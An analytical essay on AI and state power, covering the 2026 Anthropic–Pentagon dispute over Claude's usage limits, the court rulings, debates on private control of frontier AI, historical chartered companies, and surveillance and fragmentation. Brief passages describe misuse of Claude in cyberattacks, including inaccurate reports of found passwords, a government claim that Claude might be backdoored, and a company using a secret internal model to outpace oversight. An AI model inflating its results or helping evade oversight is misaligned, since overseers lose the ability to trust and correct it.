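Norway and Botswana set the terms for their oil and diamonds while companies still needed permission to drill and dig. An AI company needs no such permission, and a government may come to rely on its product before the two have agreed who decides how to use it. In early 2026, the United States government and Anthropic fought publicly over who had that authority when the military was already using Anthropic's model.

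### Two uses that Anthropic ruled out

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the terms. The department faced fewer restrictions than ordinary customers. It could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and kill targets without a human decision.

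Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. Once it had handed over a finished model, it could not see what the department asked, change the model or switch it off. Unlike Musk, who could refuse Starlink coverage on the day of an operation, Anthropic could only withhold the next model or train it differently.

In the autumn of 2025 the US defence department wanted to put Claude on its own AI platform and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to decide whom to kill, and that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The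 department replied that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

Two misunderstandings, or possibly real disagreements, made things worse. Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the department could call them to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, took this to mean that officers would need a company's approval mid-operation. In January, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, while officials followed the raid on screens that included Claude. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* quotes a Semafor report that an Anthropic official discussed the raid with an executive at Palantir, a defence software company. The executive thought Anthropic disapproved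 and told the Pentagon so. Amodei assured the department his company had no objection.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and bar it from working with the department or its partners. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. That 1950 law lets the government require companies to put defence orders first. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

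Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The same day, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply its models for classified work. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and on March 4 Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

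Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic was a far bigger threat than the loss of its government contracts. Suppose Tarn sells services worth 500 billion crowns a year, of which the Halvian government buys 10 billion and companies that also supply the army buy 200 billion. The government would cut Tarn's sales by 2% if it cancelled its own orders, and by up to 42% if it also made army suppliers choose between Tarn and the army. If Tarn rents its data centres from one of those suppliers, it may also be unable to serve its remaining customers. Anthropic was exposed in this way because it ran its models on computers owned by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all supply the American military.

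Hegseth's announcement went further than the law, which let him exclude a supplier from certain sensitive military systems but not forbid defence contractors to do unrelated business with it.

### Two courts disagree

The department had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so on March 9 the company sued in two courts.

| Law behind the designation | Court | Ruling | Position in November 2026 |
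|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 law on sensitive military systems | District court in San Francisco | For Anthropic, August 27 | Permanently blocked |
| 2018 law on federal supply chains | Appeals court in Washington | For the government by two votes to one, September 25 | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March while the case continued. Lin (2026) made clear that the department could lawfully stop using Claude and change supplier. In August she ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The department had claimed that Anthropic might sabotage Claude through a backdoor, but it dropped most of that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its type. It then relied mainly on a lack of "trust". Lin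 found this hard to reconcile with the government's conduct, because officials were by then discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

The appeals court in Washington was more deferential. In April it declined to suspend the other designation during "an active military conflict", the war with Iran, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it upheld the designation. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's intentions, but thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse military tasks. Under this law, what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the ruling. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not aimed at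 a contractor that enforced its restrictions openly.

The rulings rest on different laws and emphasise different parts of a company's control over its model. Lin stressed that Anthropic could not alter a model it had already delivered, while the appeals court focused on Anthropic's power to decide how Claude behaves when building it. Both points are true, but the appeals court's matters more to a customer that expects to need a new model every few months.

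The appeals ruling could have effects well beyond Anthropic. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government can now use a power associated with hostile suppliers against an American company whose restrictions obstruct it. Seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that Hegseth had announced his decision before finding reasons for it, and that developers would stop building safeguards if the department could blacklist them for any safeguard it disliked.

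On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

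By then neither side had made the other give in. The department had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred its suppliers from using Claude in their military work, but Anthropic had kept the two limits. The company says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars, yet it raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing on November 19, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is about 400 times the maximum value of its 2025 military agreement. A developer that lived mainly on government contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

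### Should a company be able to refuse?

Some writers who disliked the government's methods still thought it had to win. The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (Noahpinion) that a government needs a monopoly on force, because it can't make laws or keep people safe if a private militia can defeat its army. That is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs. Many people in the AI industry expect their systems to become at least as powerful as nuclear weapons, so Smith concludes that a developer demanding full control of such a system is in effect demanding a private nuclear arsenal. In his view, if several developers succeeded, their chief executives would be warlords and existing governments would survive in name only.

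The technology analyst Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, argues that law counts only as far as someone can enforce it. He says that if a private company had invented the atomic bomb and tried to dictate terms to the army, the government would have had every reason to destroy the company. He thinks that unless Anthropic accepts a subordinate position, the government will eventually break the company or remove its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He also objects that Amodei, unlike the president and Congress, was not elected.

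Both arguments are mostly about the future, and Thompson accepts that today's models do not rival the American military. Anthropic had no armed force, and declining to sell a service is not a use of force. Likewise, a doctor who refuses to take part in executions does not threaten the state's monopoly on violence, even if the prison has trouble finding another doctor. Smith's argument would be much stronger if a developer's AI could overpower an army, or if an army consisted of machines the developer could disable.

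In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, agrees with the government that private companies probably should not use contracts to set policy for the military. But military contracts often restrict how the buyer may use a product, and two administrations had accepted these limits. He thinks the department should have cancelled the contract and told its other suppliers not to accept similar terms. By threatening the rest of Anthropic's business instead, it signaled to every investor that the government would ruin a company that refused its terms. By the same logic, the military could demand everyone's search records from Google and blacklist the company if it refused.

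Ball also warns against assuming that government control is the same as democratic control. If a president can make any developer remove its limits, the president would have fewer people to persuade, and Congress and the public may have no more say over military AI than they had before.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, written before the deadline, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues that the Pentagon could refuse terms it disliked but had no right to rewrite terms it had already accepted. He says it could replace Claude with a model from OpenAI or Google, with some inconvenience. He would have preferred the Defense Production Act to the blacklist, because the government would then have had to publicly force unwilling scientists to work for it.

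In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes the department's case better than Hegseth's posts did. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its product once the military depends on it, because commanders can't base plans on a tool that might not do what they ask.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether the government can turn to another AI developer. Alexander says he might see a national security problem if there were no other AI companies. While several developers are within months of one another, the government can replace one that refuses and lose little. If one developer pulled far ahead, its terms of use would begin to work like law for anyone who needed the best system, including the army. The government would then have a much stronger reason to override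 those terms, and doing so would give the president a much more powerful tool.

### From buying to owning

A government has many ways to control a company on its territory, and most of them fall short of taking it over.

| Means | American example | What the government gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Cancelling Anthropic's contracts | Influence over terms | The company may have plenty of other customers |
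| Regulation | Export controls on advanced chips | A say in who gets the technology | Officials have to detect violations |
| Compulsory orders | The Defense Production Act | First call on a company's products | The company's engineers may not cooperate |
| Partial ownership | The "golden share" in U.S. Steel | A veto over certain decisions | It covers only those decisions |
| Nationalisation | The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | Command of the whole enterprise | High cost, and key staff may leave |

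Compulsory orders work best for goods that a company already makes, as when the government tells a factory to deliver its steel to a shipyard first. It is less clear that the government could make a developer retrain a model, which is closer to ordering someone to invent something. The engineers could work slowly or resign, and officials might struggle to tell whether poor results came from a lack of effort or a difficult problem. Since a model's refusals come from its training, using the Act as the department threatened would have solved only part of its problem.

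Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, in their 2024 report *Soft Nationalization*, expect the United States to take control of AI developers gradually and in parts. The government could vet their staff, set security rules for their data centres, restrict their exports and foreign investors, or demand a say in their management. It could combine these powers as the technology became more important, without having to buy or run the companies. The forecast is plausible because each step resembles something the government already does in other industries. In 2025 it acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, and a golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the firm.

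Partial control also makes it harder to see who is responsible. Suppose the Halvian government has a veto over Tarn's new models, the army has its own copy and Tarn's board chooses the engineers. If the president uses a model to spy on his opponents, the government can blame Tarn's design, and Tarn can say officials approved the model. If the government had nationalised Tarn outright, voters and courts would at least know the model was the government's.

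### What the atomic precedent shows

The Atomic Energy Act went as far as any American law has in taking a technology out of private hands. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the bomb programme from the army in January 1947. The commission owned all fissile material in the country and nearly all the plants that could make it. Information about atomic weapons was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even outside the government, and nobody could patent an atomic weapon.

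Companies did much of the work in the US nuclear weapons program. Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge and General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, both under contract. The contractors supplied managers and engineers, while the government owned the material and decided what to do with the bombs. Under a similar arrangement for AI, a developer's staff could keep their jobs while the state took ownership of the chips and weights.

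But the comparison has a serious weakness. The government had paid for the bomb programme from the beginning, so in 1946 Congress mostly moved an industry from one part of the state to another. Nationalising today's AI developers would mean taking companies from their shareholders, whom the constitution requires the government to compensate. Investors valued Anthropic alone at more than $1 trillion when it listed its shares. Model weights are also much easier to carry away than a uranium plant, and millions of people already use AI, whereas almost nobody outside the government had any use for plutonium. Congress loosened the government's monopoly in 1954 so that private companies could build nuclear power stations under licence.

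A president also cannot seize a company just because the country is at war. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The steel companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. Although Truman commanded the army, his officials obeyed the court, and he gave the mills back that day.

### Could a company move faster than the state?

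All these means depend on the government still being stronger when it decides to use them. Cotra's reasoning about leads suggests it might not be, if automated research turned a few months' lead into a system that no human institution could resist.

If AI progress sped up enough, a company could start a lawsuit against the government with a useful office assistant and have a far more capable system by the time of the ruling, one that officials had never tested. In the Anthropic dispute, the two sides negotiated for 85 days between the December meeting and Hegseth's ban. The department then gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and the appeals court took 200 days to rule. At ten times the recent pace of progress, the best AI would gain 35 points on Epoch's index during the negotiations and another 82 before the ruling. The total is about seven times the gap between Claude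 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

One objection is that a threatened government would not wait for the lawsuit. Smith expects any state to try to seize frontier AI as soon as the technology seems likely to become a weapon of mass destruction. Hegseth gave Anthropic a three-day deadline, and federal agencies began blocking Claude within hours of Trump's order. Soldiers could close a data centre even faster, and a company would need a long time to build enough robots, factories and power stations to stop them.

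This reply is convincing if the company openly defies the state. It is weaker if officials do not know how far ahead the company is, which could happen if the company used its best model only internally. Officials might also notice the company's lead but choose not to act, because they want it to stay ahead of China or fear what would happen if the tax office and the hospitals lost its service. A president might also make a deal with the company's leaders, and the state's power over developers would then protect the company rather than restrain it.

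### When companies did govern

Businesses have governed large territories before. The most successful was the East India Company, which began in 1600 with a royal charter for English trade in Asia. Later charters let it hold courts, raise troops and make war on non-Christian rulers. But the charters came from kings who did not rule India, and for a century and a half they gave the company little more than trading posts. When it went to war with the Mughal Empire in the 1680s, it lost, paid a fine and begged the emperor's pardon.

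By the 1750s the empire had largely broken up into provinces under their own rulers. In 1757 about 3,000 company troops under Robert Clive defeated a much larger army at Plassey, in Bengal, mainly because one of the enemy commanders had secretly agreed to hold back in return for the throne. In 1765 the emperor gave the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The company now used Indian farmers' taxes to pay Indian soldiers, who conquered more land for it to tax. Tilly found the same cycle among European lords. By the early nineteenth century the company had well over 100,000 soldiers.

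Parliament took this power back slowly. In 1767 it made the company pay £400,000 a year for keeping its Indian revenues. By 1772 a famine in Bengal and a banking crisis in Europe had nearly bankrupted the company. When it asked for help, Parliament lent it £1.4 million and in return imposed new rules on how it governed. An act of 1784 put its political decisions under a board of ministers, and later acts ended its trade. After a huge rebellion in 1857, Parliament transferred its territories and army to the Crown. The company did not use force to resist, though thousands of its European soldiers protested and went home.

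The Hudson's Bay Company shows that a charter could give a company little actual power. In 1670 Charles II made it the owner and ruler of all the land draining into Hudson Bay, about a third of modern Canada. The company had a few hundred employees at scattered trading posts, and the Indigenous nations who lived there went on governing themselves. In 1849 several hundred armed Métis, people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, gathered outside a company court at Red River, near today's Winnipeg, where a Métis trader, Guillaume Sayer, was on trial for breaking the company's fur monopoly. The court convicted Sayer but let him go without punishment, and other traders stopped taking the monopoly seriously.

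The Hudson's Bay Company gave up its territory in 1869 for £300,000 and a share of the farmland. Canada then sent surveyors and a governor without consulting the people of Red River. The residents turned the governor back and set up their own government under Louis Riel, and Canada had to negotiate before it could take over. London could transfer the company's legal rights on paper, but it could not transfer authority over the residents because the company had never had enough of it.

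Both companies were far stronger abroad than at home. The East India Company overcame Indian rulers when it had local taxes, local soldiers and rivals it could set against one another. It lacked these advantages in Britain, where Parliament could act against its directors, shareholders and charter. Today's American developers are in the same position in the United States. A company is more likely to acquire governing powers in a small, divided country that depends on it for revenue and defence, particularly if the company's home government approves.

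Distance protected the East India Company from London's control for a long time. A letter from London and its reply could take a year, so officials in Bengal acted first and explained themselves later. A developer whose AI did a year's research in a month could put a regulator in much the same position as London, even if their offices were close together. Parliament always had the power to control the company, but it took 85 years from its first major reform to end company rule, partly because that rule was profitable for Britain.

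### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described the accord as a promise to "self-police". It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

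Gizmodo reported that on October 4 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". A president can create an office and choose its head, but the office would generally need a law from Congress to license models or fine developers. The accord and the Force therefore gave the government less power over AI companies than it already had through procurement and export controls.

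A government can act before a company becomes too powerful only if it knows what the company has built. An outside auditor could help, but would add very little if it saw only finished products and reported only to the company's board. The company would be much less likely to gain a lead in secret if the auditor could examine unreleased models, including those kept for internal use, and had to report dangerous ones to the government.

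The accord did not end the government's quarrel with Anthropic either. On November 20 Michael said on television that the company was still "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government was relying on Anthropic to police the company's own work on superintelligence while defending in court the government's decision not to trust it with a military contract.

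## Could AI weaken governments from below, or help them hold on?

A government can also lose authority without any one company challenging it. Unlike the Pentagon in its dispute, a tax office that receives a million appeals written by AI has no single opponent to bargain with or blacklist. Some writers expect governments to weaken this way, as millions of people and many small groups gain new abilities at once. Others expect AI to help governments watch people, collect taxes and run distant provinces better than they ever have.

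### Printing presses and x-ray glasses

In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays from the Foundation for American Innovation, the economist Samuel Hammond argues that AI could weaken governments. He asks readers to imagine that everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that let them see through walls and clothing. People could get used to being seen, line their walls with lead, or have the government ban the glasses and send inspectors. A voluntary agreement not to wear the glasses would fail, because each person would gain by wearing them whatever the others did. AI similarly reveals information that people assumed was hidden. For example, software can already work out what someone is typing from the sound of the keys.

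Hammond worries most about a period when harmful uses spread faster than defences. A few people could then change life for everyone, as nineteen hijackers did for air travellers in 2001. A government might respond by watching everybody. If it failed to respond, people would turn to private organisations for protection.

Hammond's historical model is the printing press. By the 1640s, cheap printing was helping English religious dissenters find one another while king and Parliament fought over who had the right to rule. Printing was by then about two centuries old, so the timing fits only loosely, and Hammond grants that the civil war had many causes. He also says that printing eventually helped consolidate the nation state, and England's government had far more revenue at the end of the seventeenth century than at the start. If AI followed the same path, political authority might fragment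 at first and consolidate later.

The third essay in Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* explains how private organisations might take over a government's work. People rely on governments partly because some things are hard to arrange privately, such as checking that a stranger's taxi is safe. Ride-hailing apps made this easier. By his figures, taxis' share of taxi and ride-hailing trips in New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and the apps' ratings replaced much of what a public commission had done. He expects AI to do the same to product inspection, commercial courts and policing. In his scenario, by the 2040s many American cities have become company towns with checkpoints, and militias roam parts of the countryside.

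The taxi example is weaker evidence of fragmentation than it looks. Uber changed who checked the drivers, but London could still refuse to renew Uber's licence, as it did in 2017 and 2019, and Uber had to go to court to keep operating. Hammond points out elsewhere in the series that liberal countries already leave much surveillance to private organisations such as employers and data brokers. These organisations rely on the state's courts to enforce their contracts. A gated town in Halvia would begin to fragment authority only if its guards could keep out the national police.

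### When everyone can file an appeal

Hammond's other mechanism, which does not need private armies, is that AI could generate lawsuits, tax schemes and regulatory filings faster than officials could read them. In his scenario, tax audits collapse because AI accountants make everyone's affairs more complicated, and the courts have so many cases that businesses turn to private arbitrators.

AI could quickly weaken a government's ability to collect taxes, even if nobody defied it. In a Halvian example, the country's tax tribunal receives 100,000 appeals a year and can decide 110,000. Then AI makes a well-argued appeal free to write, and the number rises to 500,000. After a year, 390,000 cases are waiting, enough to occupy the tribunal for three and a half years. If people can delay payment while they wait, even more will appeal. But if the tribunal's own AI let it decide five times as many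 cases, it could handle 550,000 a year and no backlog would form.

Hammond assumes that the American government changes little, and he calls his timeline informed speculation. But a government might need to do more than buy AI. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department that tried fraud-detection software. The software identified companies that inspectors confirmed did not exist, but the department had no clear procedure for acting on the results, and follow-up was slow and inconsistent.

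### The narrow corridor

Bullock and his co-authors worry about governments becoming too strong as well as too weak. They borrow a framework from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty needs both a capable state and a society strong enough to restrain it. Acemoglu and Robinson call a state that overpowers society a "despotic Leviathan", after Hobbes's name for the sovereign, and one too weak to keep order or provide services an "absent Leviathan". In the corridor between the two, state and society each grow stronger in response to the other.

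*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to score how countries have moved over time. Britain and the United States end up inside the corridor, China and Iran on the despotic side, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo near the bottom for both state and society. Colombia is a "paper Leviathan", a state that looks more complete in law than it is in practice. The details need checking, because the paper says Congolese state power peaked under Mobutu and then collapsed around 1960, which is five years before he became president.

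Authority is fragmented only on the side of the corridor where the state is absent. A country that drifts to the despotic side still has one government, which has gained what Mann calls despotic power.

AI could strengthen or weaken a government by changing how much of society it can see, which the political scientist James Scott called legibility. A state can tax and regulate only what it can record. AI could help governments analyse camera feeds and payments as they happen. But it could also help people invent false identities or hide money in chains of companies, and billions of AI agents acting for their users might produce more activity than any government office could track. Bullock and colleagues call this a "legibility arms race". Electronic payments, for instance, made India's economy easier to monitor, while cryptocurrencies opened new ways to launder money.

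Governments can refuse to protect property that its owner hasn't registered, an advantage in this race that doesn't depend on having better AI. A Halvian who wants a court to defend her claim to a house has to tell the land registry that she owns it, however well her AI can hide her other assets. Income from online work would be much easier to hide. A government losing the arms race could therefore shift its taxes towards land and buildings, and would probably not run out of money.

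A government that adopts AI faster than criminals do could become oppressive without passing any new law. Many laws are tolerable only because officials ignore most violations, and AI could catch them all. In 2022, for example, American regulators had Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs. Human drivers often do the same at empty junctions and police rarely bother with them, but the software made every case visible. Bullock's *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* argues that a government that adopts AI too slowly lets criminals outpace it, while one that adopts it too fast, with too few safeguards, risks building a surveillance state.

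Mustafa Suleyman expects concentration and fragmentation to happen together. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, he compares AI to the internet, where anyone can open a shop but a few companies own the platforms. The largest companies could take on more of the work of states, while cheap AI, robots and solar power could let small communities and armed movements run their own schools, clinics and defences.

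One of Suleyman's models for this is Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement that has its own army, hospitals and welfare services as well as seats in parliament. But Hezbollah has always depended on Iran for much of its money and many of its weapons. In 2024 Israel killed most of Hezbollah's leaders, and the Syrian government, which had let the group's supplies through, collapsed. In August 2025 Lebanon's government told the national army to draw up a plan for disarming Hezbollah.

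### If the best AI stays with a few suppliers

These arguments mostly assume that AI spreads. So far it has, with open-weight models only months behind the best closed ones. But authority could also fragment in countries where nobody owns a frontier system.

If Halvia's neighbour has frontier AI and gives one of the twelve governors private access to it, along with drones and money, that governor can ignore the president, even though he could not build or copy the system himself. Authority in Halvia then begins to fragment, while control of AI remains as concentrated as before. But the governor now answers to the neighbour, which can cut him off whenever the president offers it a better deal.

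Sudan's civil war has followed this pattern with ordinary weapons. In 2024, United Nations experts reported credible evidence that arms were reaching the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces from the United Arab Emirates, which denies supplying them. In May 2025, the group attacked Port Sudan, then the seat of the army's government, for several days with long-range drones it could not have made itself. The attacks hit the army's main port and airport.

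Powerful AI could also spread through leaks. For years the US National Security Agency kept secret a tool for breaking into Windows computers. Hackers published it in April 2017, and a month later someone used it in WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted a third of England's hospital trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. Microsoft had already issued a fix, so WannaCry hit computers that didn't have it installed. A leaked AI model might be harder to contain, because it could keep finding new flaws after the earlier ones were fixed.

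Regions could also lose protection. If AI made attacks cheap but only a few suppliers could provide a good defence, those suppliers would choose whom to defend, presumably allies and paying customers. If a poor province's government could then no longer keep the power on, the province might accept help from anyone who could.

Even rich states might control their armies less firmly. Barrett-Taylor and Ford argue in *Eroding Sovereignty in the Age of “War as a Service”* that armed forces, which used to buy equipment, now rent data storage, software and AI from a few companies. An expired licence or a server failure could stop a military system from working. They conclude that the state's monopoly on force depends on its suppliers' willingness to keep serving it. How much it depends on them varies by contract. The Pentagon, for example, had its own copy of Claude, which Anthropic could not switch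 off. Even where a state depends on one company, that dependence does not create a rival army.

### What armed groups and hackers have done

Drones have already given armed groups abilities that used to require an air force. From November 2023 the Houthis, who govern much of northern Yemen, attacked more than 100 merchant ships with missiles and drones and sank four. Egypt's income from the Suez Canal fell by about 60% in 2024 as ships sailed around Africa instead. In August 2025 an armed group in Colombia used a drone to destroy a police helicopter, killing at least twelve officers.

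It is less clear that drones help such groups take and keep territory. The Houthis captured Yemen's capital in 2014, years before their attacks on shipping. In Myanmar, three ethnic armies used drones heavily in an offensive that began in October 2023, and in August 2024 they captured a regional army headquarters. The government then ended the rebels' advantage in these cheap weapons by buying many more of its own, much as governments once did with rifles. During 2025 its army retook several towns, helped by conscription and by Chinese pressure on the rebels.

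Very little of this involved advanced AI. People piloted most of these drones or set their routes in advance, so the record shows the effects of cheap drones. AI that could choose targets without a pilot might help small groups more, because trained pilots are scarce and enemies can jam the signals they use to control drones.

The evidence from cyberattacks involves AI more directly. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and had sometimes demanded ransoms of more than $500,000. In November it reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 targets. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers got into only a few, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did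 not work.

These are Anthropic's reports about its own product, and outsiders could not check most of the details. They suggest one advantage of concentrated control, since the company noticed the attacks and banned the attackers' accounts. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer would have been monitoring how they used it.

Even a devastating cyberattack may not reduce a government's authority for long. In April 2022, before tools like these existed, a criminal gang called Conti began attacking nearly 30 Costa Rican public bodies. It disrupted the tax and customs systems for weeks, and the new president declared a national emergency. The gang could stop officials from working, but when it then called on Costa Ricans to overthrow their government, they did not obey. The government refused to pay, and Conti broke up soon afterwards.

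### Cameras after protests

There is also evidence that AI helps governments stay in power. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether Chinese authorities bought facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether it worked. They compared 344 prefectures (administrative areas below the provinces), using news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 and records of purchases from facial-recognition companies, which they found by searching almost three million government contracts.

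Police and other security agencies bought more AI in the quarter after unrest. On average in the study, about 18 extra incidents in a prefecture led to roughly 0.7 more contracts than the usual 1.7 per quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, which suggests that officials were reacting to it.

Prosperous or fast-changing places might have both more unrest and more AI, so the researchers also used the weather, much as Abramson had used climate. They used an algorithm to select combinations of 18 weather measurements that predicted where unrest would break out on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. Unrest linked to the weather led to a larger increase, of about 1.2 or 1.3 contracts.

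Researchers also used weather to test whether the AI reduced protests. Weather that usually led to protests had less effect in prefectures whose security agencies had already acquired more facial recognition. AI bought by hospitals, schools and public banks did not have this effect. Agencies that bought more AI also later hired fewer police, and a larger share of their new recruits did skilled desk work. This supports the idea that a modern secret police could manage with fewer people.

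The companies benefited too. Within two years of winning its first contract from a prefecture with high unrest, a company was producing about 49% more software, including products for private customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. Government spending on repression therefore helped fund AI that Chinese companies could sell to other governments.

Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason China is stable. News from a censored country is an imperfect record of unrest, although they argue that censors tend to allow news of local protests and that their counts match those of Radio Free Asia. They infer the political motive for a contract from its timing, because the contracts do not state one. Weather can also affect how easily police move. The method measures everyday protest, which is very different from an uprising. In November 2022, people in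 many Chinese cities protested against covid restrictions despite the cameras. Police traced some of them afterwards, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

In the main analysis, local authorities bought the facial recognition systems. The systems helped the Chinese state as a whole because Beijing can dismiss the officials who run them. If Halvia's twelve governors bought the same systems with local taxes, each could use them against the president's supporters.

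More recent reports describe how far such uses have spread but do not measure results in the same way. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had banned accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users wanted help designing tools to monitor social media. *The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes the use of AI in Chinese policing, courts and prisons. Governments can now use language models to analyse what people write as well as recognising their faces, so the effect on dissent may well be larger than in 2020, but neither report tests this.

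### Does the capital still need the provinces?

Surveillance helps a government find opponents, but to run a country from the capital, it also has to know what is happening in each district. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who often can't put it into words. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens this objection because it can turn local know-how into data that others can use and lets headquarters process far more of that data.

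Their model compares a company that owns its branches with one whose local managers own them. Central ownership is certain to be more efficient if:

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

N is the number of branches and K is how many of them headquarters can follow closely. λ measures how much more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters coordinates the branch with others. α is the share of that effort's value the manager could produce without headquarters.

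In a chain with 12 branches and an α of 0.2, headquarters might be able to follow only three branches. Coordination would then have to make a manager's effort nearly five times as valuable to guarantee that central ownership was better. If AI let headquarters follow all 12, coordination would only have to make that effort 24% more valuable.

Companies began to centralize decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores by satellite in 1987 and later chose each store's stock centrally. The share of American retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017, though information technology was only one of the causes. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list limits to centralization.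 AI may handle rare situations badly, some decisions have to be made faster than a signal can travel, and laws may require a person on the spot to decide.

Part of this argument also applies to governments. Like the magnates Tilly's kings relied on, a governor has leverage over the central government if only his staff know who owns which field and who is hiding income. If AI could work this out from satellite images and payment records, he would be easier to replace.

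But the people in the model choose whichever arrangement produces the most value and then divide the gains. A real governor has no reason to accept a more efficient system if he would lose his position. He might feed it false data, much as Chinese officials exaggerated harvests in 1958 to please their superiors. The state then took too much grain, which contributed to a catastrophic famine. An AI system could catch some such lies, but only if it had information that local officials did not control.

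A governor could also use AI himself. The provinces of Halvia depend on the capital partly because it has the economists, lawyers and engineers. With a capable model of his own, a governor could run a tax office or draft a budget without them. The chapter allows for this, since knowledge that headquarters used to monopolise can also spread outwards. It still predicts that central control will win where the parts depend heavily on one another, as provinces do if they share a power grid.

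Governments also have to worry about officials who deal directly with the public, such as police officers and benefits clerks. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) summarises an argument by Sparks and Jayaram that replacing these officials with AI would free people from the whims of individual clerks. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) suggests that AI may move officials' discretion to other people instead of removing it. A Halvian clerk who no longer decides who gets a pension has lost that power to whoever sets the software's rules, who might be a minister, a governor or an engineer at Tarn.

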